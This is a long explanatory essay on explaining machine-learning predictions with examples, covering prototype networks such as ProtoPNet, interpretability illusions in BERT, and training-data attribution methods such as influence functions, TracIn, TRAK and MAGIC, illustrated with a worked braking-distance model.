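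Prototypes summarise data, but they explain a particular prediction only if the input is typical. Although A is the most typical car on record, a driver at speed 3 learns more from C.

In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, people assigned new photographs to one of six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 55% with the same number of random photographs. With all the photographs, a hundred for each species, they got only 56% right and took longest. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the number, but the study had just four participants. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper added that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped as much as the ones MMD-critic picked.

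### Networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes

Rudin's proposal to replace opaque models with readable ones seemed least promising for photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, presents a readable image model based on examples. The network, ProtoPNet, identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It classifies a picture in three steps.

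1. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small calculations all over the picture, turn it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is a list of numbers that represents one region.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype. There are ten prototypes for each of 200 species. The similarity score is log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score.
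3. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

During training, a prototype is only a list of numbers. The loss is lower when each picture has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and its cells are far from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces every prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so each prototype corresponds to a piece of a real picture that a person can look at.

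Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head matched the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training data with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched another prototype with a score of 4.392. These scores went into the total that decided the species. Chen and colleagues also tested six versions of ProtoPNet against ordinary networks of the same design. Four were less accurate, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and two were more accurate.

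Most explanations by example come from a separate search after the model has made its prediction. In ProtoPNet the comparisons are part of the computation, so they certainly contributed to the result. But a similarity score of 6.499 only means that two lists of numbers are close. The reader has to assume that they are close because both pictures show the same sort of head.

### An example of what?

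The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at more rabbits won't settle which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also its parts and stages.

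Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same emeralds therefore support two different predictions about emeralds not examined by then, and a person who prefers "green" is relying on something besides the emeralds.

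Anyone who receives an example as an explanation faces a version of these puzzles. A photograph of a robin on a birch branch is an example of a robin, a red breast, a small bird, a birch and a picture taken in daylight. Mann (2024) analyses this problem in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, using Catherine Elgin's philosophy. An example has countless features but stands for only a few, which the reader must identify. The reader must also find out how widely those features are shared, since a red breast might appear in all the pictures that the model calls robins or only in a minority.

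Mann compares an illustration in a field guide with a snapshot of an atypical bird surrounded by other birds. The illustration shows a typical bird, emphasises the features that distinguish the species and leaves out the rest. She argues that most methods for explaining image classifiers produce something like the snapshot.

If she is right, examples do lose nothing to paraphrase, but that isn't much of an advantage. The field guide is easier to learn from because an illustrator left out most of the information. The illustrator could do that because ornithologists already knew which features matter, but for a network that is what we want to find out.

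Some researchers who work with prototypes seem to accept the point. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a further explanation to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes. The addition is sensible, but it suggests that examples can't do without words.

### Patterns that belong to the data set

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to use examples to interpret the units of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran the model on more than 600,000 sentences from four collections. For a given unit in the last layer, they took the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most and looked for what those sentences had in common.

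The top sentences for unit 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, and it seemed obvious that the unit detected song titles, or questions of that form. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and opened with a date. Those from novels were about characters who pulled a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or a pocket. Anyone who had seen only one of the three sets would have felt sure they knew what the unit detected.

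Unit 221 was not unusual. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a unit's ranking or had been drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and in 14% of the random sets. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences by random mixtures of units, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the top sets from these rankings.

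Part of the explanation is that BERT's representations of similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences that score highest in any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and have something in common, whatever the direction means. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten from a different collection form a different group of similar sentences. People are also good at finding patterns. One annotator reported about one pattern for every two sets, while another reported more than three for every two.

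The units did carry some meaning, since some words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of word-unit pairs. But a reader couldn't have found these trends by looking at the top ten sentences.

This is a problem for the idea that examples let us avoid naming concepts. The annotators named the pattern as soon as they saw ten sentences, and the name described only a small part of the data set. A defender can reply that further examples exposed the mistake, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets. That is good advice, but a user whose program shows three similar cases from the same training data can't follow it.

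Some units have no single correct interpretation. Olah and colleagues had already found units that responded to both cats and cars. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds most strongly to parts of pictures showing dogs, violins and oceans. It separates such a mixture into its components before anyone tries to interpret it.

### Pictures that look alike to people but not to the network

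ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if two patches look similar to a person exactly when the network gives them a high similarity score. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can fail in both directions. In one experiment, adding noise too faint for people to notice to photographs made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, although it still got the species right. Few users will encounter noise designed to mislead the network, so the paper's other experiment is more worrying.

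They chose half of the 200 species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as low-quality JPEG files. Something similar could easily happen in a data set that combined pictures from two sources. To most people the compressed photographs look almost the same as the originals. The researchers then trained three ProtoPNets on the mixture.

On compressed test photographs of those species, the networks matched heads with heads and gave high scores, as a person would expect. When the researchers used the original photographs instead, both the scores and the accuracy dropped sharply, because the networks had learned to rely partly on traces of the compression. Nobody could have learned this from the explanations, which showed one bird's head next to another.

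This is very close to Goodman's puzzle. Every training picture of such a species showed that bird and was also compressed. A person who looks at these pictures will expect the next uncompressed picture of the bird to belong with them. The network's scores depended on the compression as well as the bird.

Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes. They found that training on altered pictures makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. They worry more about medical scans than about birds, which is reasonable because anyone can tell that a bird's head doesn't match a stomach, but few people could spot the equivalent mistake in a scan.

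An artificial learner can also learn something different from examples than a person would. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught artificial learners nonsense words from pictures. Their success depended on how close the pictures were in a vision network's representation, and relatedness in meaning made no significant difference.

### Can people predict a unit's response from examples?

The failures with BERT and ProtoPNet show that examples can mislead. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how often people understand examples used to explain Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a part of the network and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

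In other trials the examples were synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting an image to maximize the activation. Olah and colleagues used such images in their semantic dictionaries to avoid accidental features, since a photograph with a floppy ear also shows the rest of the dog.

Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. A follow-up with 23 people confirmed the advantage, and those who knew about this kind of network did no better than those who didn't. The results support using examples in general, but count against the synthetic images that Olah and colleagues preferred. Irrelevant parts of a photograph, such as the rest of the dog, seem to hinder people less than the strangeness of a synthetic image.

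Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by choosing the two new photographs from opposite ends of the activation range. A user who wants to understand an ordinary prediction has a harder job. The researchers also admit they were often surprised when participants got the answer right.

Newer methods generate better synthetic images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a related test in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose which would activate a unit more. Their success depended on the kind of synthetic image they had seen and the network the unit belonged to.

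Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) challenged the task itself in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated it but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another because they could rule out the wrong answer. If the weakly activating photographs show corn, for instance, a new photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice, but a person who works this out has learned only a little about the unit.

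Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which participants could not find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active. A feature here is a pattern of activation that the researchers extracted from the network, because single units often respond to a mixture of things. Some participants had to click where the feature would be active in a new photograph, and others had to describe the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and six image networks.

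On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical clicking score was between 71 and 86, depending on the network. This is well above chance, so people learn something about a network from examples. Their descriptions also fitted the pictures better than chance. But four widely used general-purpose networks scored lower than a network of similar size trained on labelled photographs.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, but it had the lowest clicking score of the six, and their descriptions of its features agreed least. A user who feels that a set of examples makes an idea clear shouldn't take that feeling as evidence of understanding.

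### Contrasts, counterexamples and variety

Defenders of examples can answer most of this by showing more than one kind of example. A robin next to another robin can be read in many ways, but Mann points out that a robin next to a red-breasted flycatcher draws attention to whatever distinguishes them. Borowski and colleagues measured the same effect. People chose correctly 73% of the time with a single photograph, and 91% of the time with nine photographs that activated the network strongly and nine that did so weakly. In *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), each prototype of a ProtoPNet-style network comes with several patches from different training pictures. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but show different parts of different birds, the reader can tell that the colour is what counts. The change left accuracy about the same.

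In the braking model, car C stopped after 8 units at speed 2, but that example alone doesn't tell the driver whether to expect 12 or 18 units at speed 3. Cars A and B, which stopped after an average of 2 units at speed 1, help the driver choose. If distance grew in proportion to speed, C's record would imply 4 units at speed 1, which is too many. If distance grew with the square of speed, it would imply 2, which matches A and B, so 18 is the better prediction.

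But the straight line 6x − 4 fits just as well, and it gives 14 at speed 3. Most drivers would reject it because it implies that a stationary car needs −4 units to stop. They know that's wrong from experience with cars, not from the three cases. When a subject is familiar, background knowledge eliminates most of the wrong readings, and a few well-chosen examples can eliminate the rest. People have no such knowledge about a pattern that no one has ever noticed.

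A counterexample can sometimes help even when people can't perceive the relevant feature. Suppose a user sees compressed and uncompressed versions of the same bird photograph, with ProtoPNet's scores. The pictures look the same but the scores differ, so the user knows that something invisible affects the result. No collection of bird photographs would have revealed this without the scores. But someone had to suspect compression before making the comparison. The direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend also rely on a human hypothesis.

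The results of Colin and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that examples work best for alien concepts. People understood features better in networks whose broad similarity structure more closely matched human judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The rank correlation between this match and the clicking score was 0.84 on one set of human judgements and 0.71, which was not statistically significant, on another. Six networks are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, examples work best when a person and a model already group things in roughly the same way, and worst for the foreign abstractions that Olah and colleagues hoped to convey with them.

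## The case for tracing a prediction to its training data

Of the three cars on record, car C is the most similar to a car at speed 3, but it may not have influenced the prediction of 18. A stronger data-level explanation identifies the training cases that led the model to its prediction.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, argued for tracing a model's predictions to its training data. They noted that methods like LIME explain a prediction in terms of a finished model but don't explain where the model came from. Since the model's parameters come from the training data, they asked what the model would have predicted if a given training example had been missing.

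The question of how a training example affected a prediction has a right answer. Anyone with enough computing power can find it by deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the two predictions. Claims about similarity have no such test, because they depend on which features or activations somebody chose to compare. Training data attribution means estimating the answer, usually without retraining.

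### Deleting one case at a time

For the braking model we can do the whole experiment by hand:

| Training cases | Best w | Prediction at speed 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 18 | |
| B and C | 2.06 | 18.53 | +0.53 |
| A and C | 1.94 | 17.47 | −0.53 |
| A and B | 2 | 18 | 0 |

Car A stopped sooner than the fitted curve predicts, so removing it raises the curve. Removing Car B has the opposite effect. Car C is closer than A or B to the case being predicted, but removing it doesn't change the prediction, because it lies exactly on the curve fitted to A and B alone.

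Koh and Liang found the same mismatch between similarity and influence in real models. When a neural network learned to tell dogs from fish, some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. In a simpler model that compared raw pixels, pictures less similar to the fish did have less influence. So whether the training examples most similar to a case also caused its prediction depends on the model.

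Koh and Liang's most practical example is a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 who hadn't, and the retrained model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The model's weights did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang traced the wrong prediction for one child to the training data, the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. They had created this gap in the data deliberately, but similar gaps are common in medical data, and a list of the largest weights could easily miss them.

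### How the influence function avoids retraining

Retraining a model once for every training example is usually far too slow. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. Koh and Liang took the idea from statistics, and the derivation goes like this:

1. Give training case z a little extra weight ε, so that the total loss becomes Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ). With ε = 0 this is the original loss, and with ε = −1 case z drops out.
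2. At the best parameters the slope of the total loss is zero. For the original loss these parameters are θ̂.
3. A small ε moves the best parameters by a small amount Δ. The slope of the original loss, which was zero at θ̂, is now about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The extra weight adds ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), and the two must cancel.
4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).
5. Set ε = −1 to delete the case, and multiply by ∇f(x), the rate at which the prediction changes with the parameters.

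The result is

change in f(x) when z is deleted ≈ ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The loss gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) measures how hard case z still pulls on the parameters when training ends. If the model fits z exactly, there is no pull. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the loss's slopes change as the parameters move. If the loss curves sharply, a small move makes other cases fit much worse, so the parameters move little. A weak pull can move them a long way if the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

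In the braking model the total slope is 36w − 72, so the Hessian is 36. Cars A and B each contribute 2 to it, and car C contributes 32. At w = 2 the loss gradients are 2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C. The prediction at speed 3 is 9w, so it changes by 9 for each unit of w. Deleting A should therefore change the prediction by 9 × 2/36 = 0.5, deleting B by −0.5, and deleting C by 0. The true changes are 0.53, −0.53 and 0. The estimates for A and B are slightly too small in magnitude because the 36 includes the deleted car's own curvature of 2, and dividing by 34 instead would make them exact.

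A search for nearest neighbours takes no account of pull or resistance. This is why it picks C.

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so computing it in full is impractical. Koh and Liang used methods that need only the product of the Hessian with a list of numbers, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They checked the estimates by retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates matched the true changes closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and the true changes was 0.86.

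A variant of the formula estimates the effect of altering a training example instead of deleting it. Koh and Liang used it to make invisible changes to individual training pictures of dogs and fish. For 57% of the 591 test pictures that the network had classified correctly, altering one training picture and retraining the network's last layer was enough to flip the answer. The formula had correctly identified a cause of these predictions, at least when only the last layer was retrained.

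### Car C after all

Suppose a clerk had recorded 9 units for car C instead of 8. The prediction at speed 3 would have been 20. The same mistake for car A would have raised it only to 18.5. In fact, the prediction is a weighted sum of the three recorded distances:

f(3) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 8 = 18

Car C supplies 16 of the 18 units. Deleting it makes no difference only because A and B happen to imply the same curve. This doesn't make the earlier result wrong, but "Which cases caused the prediction?" has more than one reasonable meaning, and other methods use different ones.

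Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the model through training. Whenever a step of gradient descent uses training case z, TracIn credits z with the resulting drop in the loss on the test case z′. For small steps the credit is approximately

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′)

where ηₜ is the size of step t and the sum runs over the steps that used z. The product of the two gradients is positive when the change that improves the fit to z also improves the fit to z′. Few people keep the parameters from every step, so in practice the program adds up the products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

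We can break down the braking model's prediction in the same way. The prediction at speed 3 rises from 0 to 17.8 over ten steps of gradient descent from w = 0. Car C accounts for 15.8 of this rise, B for 2.8 and A for −0.8.

Representer points split a trained network's prediction into contributions from individual training cases. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proved that if training penalizes large weights in the last layer and has fully converged, the network's raw score for an input is a sum over the training cases. Each term multiplies the similarity between the two inputs in the last hidden layer by a weight, which is larger the more the training case's error would change with a small change in the network's output for it. A negative term means that the similar training case counts against the prediction. One such term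 helped explain why a network had called an antelope a deer. The training data contained many pictures of antelopes with other animals, labelled as the other animal.

Adding a penalty of w² to the braking model's loss lowers w to 1.89 and the prediction to 17.05. The method divides this prediction among the three cars. The table lists what each car contributes by being in the data, so the signs are the reverse of those for deletion.

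| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the case and retraining | −0.53 | +0.53 | 0 |
| Influence function | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| TracIn, first ten steps | −0.8 | +2.8 | +15.8 |
| Representer points, with penalty w² | −8.1 | +9.9 | +15.2 |

Garima and colleagues argue that their question is better than the one about deletion. If the training data contain two copies of an example, deleting either copy may change nothing even though the pair matters a great deal. The objection is fair, and C is a mild example of the problem, since A and B together have the same effect. But a patient who asks whether the model would have made a different prediction without certain records is asking about deletion, and she can't get that answer from TracIn.

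TracIn is good at finding wrong labels in training data. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They ranked the pictures by how much training on each one reduced the loss on that same picture, since training on the others does little to reduce the loss on a mislabelled picture. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This is useful for cleaning data, but it does little to show whether a method can explain why the model classified a new picture as a cat.

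### A common test

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, argued that researchers should judge attribution by whether it predicts what happens when the training data change. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and success at finding wrong labels may not carry over to other tasks. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
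2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the test case.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gives to the examples in it. The sum is the method's forecast of the output.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the forecasts and the true outputs.

The braking data have three subsets of two cars. The true predictions are 18.53 for B and C, 18 for A and B, and 17.47 for A and C. Influence functions rank the three subsets correctly and score 1. TracIn gives so much credit to C that it ranks the subset of A and B last, and it scores 0.5. A method that credits only the nearest neighbour scores 0.

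Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Scores based on similarity in the network's representation could not meaningfully predict the effect of changing the data, even though the examples with the highest scores often looked convincing. But the test favours methods that estimate the effect of deleting examples, so a low score for TracIn partly reflects that it measures something else.

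If the goal is to predict retrained models, one can simply retrain many models and learn from them. *Datamodels*, published in 2022, takes this approach. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a regression whose inputs record which training examples each subset contains and whose output is the trained model's answer for one test case. The weight on each example is its attribution score. The method chooses the weights β that make

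(1/m) Σ (β · 1ₛ − f(S))² + λ Σ |βᵢ|

as small as possible, where m is the number of subsets, 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for every example in subset S and a 0 for the rest, and λ sets a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. On CIFAR-10 the forecasts for new subsets were almost perfect. It is remarkable that a plain sum of scores can predict the behaviour of a deep network so well. But as Park and colleagues point out, good estimates may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

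Their alternative, TRAK, replaces the network with a model that is linear in the network's gradients, shortens the gradient vectors by random projection, and applies a formula that statisticians already used to estimate the effect of deleting one example from a linear classifier's training data. It needs only a few trained models. On CIFAR-10 and on a language task, it was about as accurate as datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation.

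### Influence functions in deep networks

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. The braking model meets both conditions, but deep networks usually meet neither.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for networks of different sizes. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation also depended on weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Within one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test picture, so a good average doesn't guarantee a reliable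 explanation of a single prediction.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable benchmark. Training the original model a little longer on all the data lowered the loss on one test picture by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph.

This doubt leads to the best defence of influence functions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources. Three of them account for most of it:

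- A network retrained from scratch can settle in a different low point of the loss, whereas the formula only looks around the current one.
- Programs usually add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, which has the same effect as keeping the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops early, so retraining mixes the effect of deleting a case with the effect of training for longer.

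The remaining two, errors from treating curves as straight and from solving the equations approximately, were usually at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate a different quantity quite accurately, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, a program starts from the trained network and adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on one example, while keeping both the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to what they were.

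In tests on handwritten digits with five kinds of network, influence estimates had a rank correlation of at most 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, but between 0.52 and 0.99 with the new quantity.

The diagnosis is convincing, but it weakens the case for influence functions. They were appealing because they seemed to show what the model would have predicted without a given training example. If Bae and colleagues are right, they show how the existing network would respond if we made it fit the example less well and otherwise left it alone. That is good enough for finding wrong labels, but it doesn't justify telling someone that the prediction would have been different if the example had never been collected. The reason for the failures also remained in dispute for a while, and Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still called it unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence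 Functions* (2023).

### One model or the average model?

Two networks trained on the same data can give different predictions, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. The data cannot explain this difference. *Datamodels* averages it out by comparing each forecast with the mean output of 100 networks trained on the same subset of the data. But a patient wants to know about the network that made her prediction, rather than the average of 100 other networks.

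Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the random choices so that the training data are the only thing that can vary. The same data then always produce the same network, and the effect of deleting an example has an exact value. Their method works backwards through the training run:

1. Start with the finished network and find how the output depends on its parameters.
2. Go back one training step, and record how the weight on each example used in that step affected the output.
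3. Work out how the output depends on the parameters before that step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's effects over all the steps.

The total is the exact influence function for the whole training run, and it doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point or training to have reached it. It is still a straight-line estimate, so on the fully trained braking model it would give 0.5 for car A, not 0.53.

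With a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, by removing 1% of the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap comes from the test, which measured predictions about a particular network, whereas TRAK was built to predict the average network. Even so, these results answer the charge that influence functions are bound to fail in deep networks, because the exact version works where the approximations failed.

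However, the method's score falls as more training data are removed, and is noticeably lower at 20%. The method also requires the output to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the examples, which many standard training procedures don't guarantee. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute the output only to the training that follows, but this leaves out the influence of the examples used in those first steps.

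The computing time depends on how many predictions one wants to explain. For one prediction, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, or 15 minutes on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor. TRAK and another approximation, EK-FAC, took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for the same task. But their computing time stays roughly constant as the number of predictions grows, while MAGIC has to be run again for each one. For a language model that took months to train, even one explanation would take too long.

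Researchers are working on both problems. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the technique behind MAGIC and shows how to modify training so that the output responds more smoothly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the influences for many predictions at once.

### Effects that no single example has

Basu and colleagues asked whether removing one picture out of 1.2 million could significantly change a model. If it can't, almost no single picture will count as a cause of a prediction, even though the data as a whole caused it. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of pictures instead.

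Most methods score a group of training examples by adding up the scores of its members, which can be inaccurate when the examples depend on each other. In the braking model, deleting A alone adds 0.53 to the prediction and deleting C alone adds nothing. Deleting both leaves only car B, so w becomes 3 and the prediction rises by 9, to 27. That increase is about 17 times the sum of the separate effects. Datamodels and MAGIC still do well because their tests remove random examples from large data sets, where few of the removed examples depend on each other. Sums are less trustworthy when someone deliberately removes every record of a certain kind.

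Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group by how much less certain the prediction would be without it. In symbols, the score of group S is

H(f | D without S) − H(f | D)

where D is the training data and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Because the score belongs to the group as a whole, it can be large for two copies of an example even if removing either copy alone costs almost nothing. It is also expensive to calculate, so for large data sets Tailor and colleagues use the uncertainty that training on S alone would remove. By that measure a second copy adds less than the first, so near-duplicates no longer each collect the full credit.

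If the three cars are our only evidence about w, and their distances are equally noisy, deleting A or B increases the variance of the prediction at speed 3 by about 6%, while deleting C makes it nine times as large. So C, which has no influence on the prediction, is the main reason to have any confidence in it. I would not call the change in variance a better measure of cause, since A and B get the same score although one pulls the prediction down and the other pulls it up. But it captures C's contribution to our confidence, which the change in the prediction misses, and it partly restores the intuition that the nearest case matters.

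### Language models

These methods are hard to apply to language models, which learn from billions of words. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. They found that in larger models the influential texts were related to the query more by theme and less by shared wording. But the influence dropped to almost nothing when they reversed the order of the key phrases. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues used a similar approach to compare factual questions with mathematical reasoning. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but for reasoning problems they usually didn't contain the answer and often showed how to reach it, such as with a formula or code.

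If this is right, a model that solves a new equation isn't simply retrieving the answer from a similar page. It would be hard to discover this from a local rule or a list of neighbours. But EK-FAC is one of the methods that did no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B. Their test was about removing random fine-tuning examples from one run, so it doesn't refute the patterns Grosse and Ruis found. It does make it risky to tell a user that a particular document caused an answer.

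*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that shaped a model's behaviour from sources that support what it says. People often expect attribution to find the sources, but the paper cites work in which the influential examples for a factual answer didn't state the fact. The model had instead learned from them about the people or relations involved. *DataDignity* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find sources. Its researchers write fake encyclopedia articles, continue a language model's training on them, and ask questions about each article. An attribution method then has to find the right article among decoys. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know which article is the source, which is rarely possible with ordinary web text. However, a method that passes the test may just be good at matching text.

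Matlin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues that shows how widely an effect can be spread across training data. Coalson's team used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a model with 160 million parameters produce toxic text. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Whole documents were the wrong unit for finding the causes, because their scores mixed up toxic passages with common function words and with odd words in harmless text. When the team instead suppressed the influence of about 2% of the words, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and the method worked for models with up to a billion parameters.

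Matlin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. A ranking of past documents isn't enough, because a model may have nothing left to learn from a text it once learned from. Researchers should instead use attribution to form a hypothesis about which property makes text useful, then test it on new data against ways of choosing text that take less compute, with the same total budget. Their position fails if attribution does worse than these methods. This is a demanding and fair test of usefulness, but as they admit, it doesn't test explanation, since a change to the data can succeed for reasons other than the one that suggested it.

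### Credit that people can game

Some organisations plan to use attribution to divide money as well as to explain predictions. For instance, several hospitals might train a model together without sharing their records and divide the proceeds according to each hospital's measured contribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant can greatly increase its score by adding a few synthetic examples to its own training data. The shared model's accuracy stays about the same, so the only sign of trouble for the other hospitals would be that most of them receive smaller payments.

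## What a rule leaves out and what an example leaves out

A driver who asks why the braking model predicts a stopping distance of 18 at speed 3 could get the rule that each extra unit of speed adds about 12 units of distance, or the three cases the model was trained on. Two cars at speed 1 stopped after 1 and 3 units, and one at speed 2 stopped after 8.

| What the driver wants to know | From the rule | From the cases |
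|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance at speed 3.1 | 19.2 | Depends on the pattern the driver infers |
| Fastest car on record | Missing | Speed 2 |
| How much cars at the same speed differ | Missing | 2 units at speed 1 |

The rule is accurate near speed 3, but a driver who reads it can't tell that the model has no data for speeds above 2. If brakes overheat at speed 2.5, the true distance could be much longer than 18. A driver who reads the cases sees this gap immediately, but has to guess how the prediction changes with speed.

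You can't work out either explanation from the other. Suppose a thousand cars at speeds from 0 to 5 had each stopped after exactly 2x² units. The model and the rule would be the same, but the prediction of 18 would deserve far more trust. Now suppose the programmer had fitted the straight line 6x − 4 to the original three cars. The rule would be that each extra unit of speed adds 6 units to the stopping distance, but the driver would still see the same three cars.

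### Simplifying for the reader or leaving the reader to generalise

Whoever writes a rule simplifies the model for the reader, and anyone who can run the model can measure the resulting error. At speed 4, for example, the rule gives 30 and the model gives 32. A reader who is given examples instead has to generalise from them, and nobody can measure the error until the reader gives an answer.

Selecting examples is also a way of simplifying. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that most techniques for explaining a finished model approximate something, and examples are only a sample of the data. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes the resulting trade-off for models that base each prediction directly on particular training examples. An explanation is complete if it includes every example that supported the prediction, and simple if it includes only a few. Car C supplies 16 of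 the 18 units in the braking prediction, so showing C alone is simple but leaves 2 units unexplained. We can show all three cars, but with a million photographs somebody has to choose which ones to show, and a poor choice can mislead even though every photograph is real.

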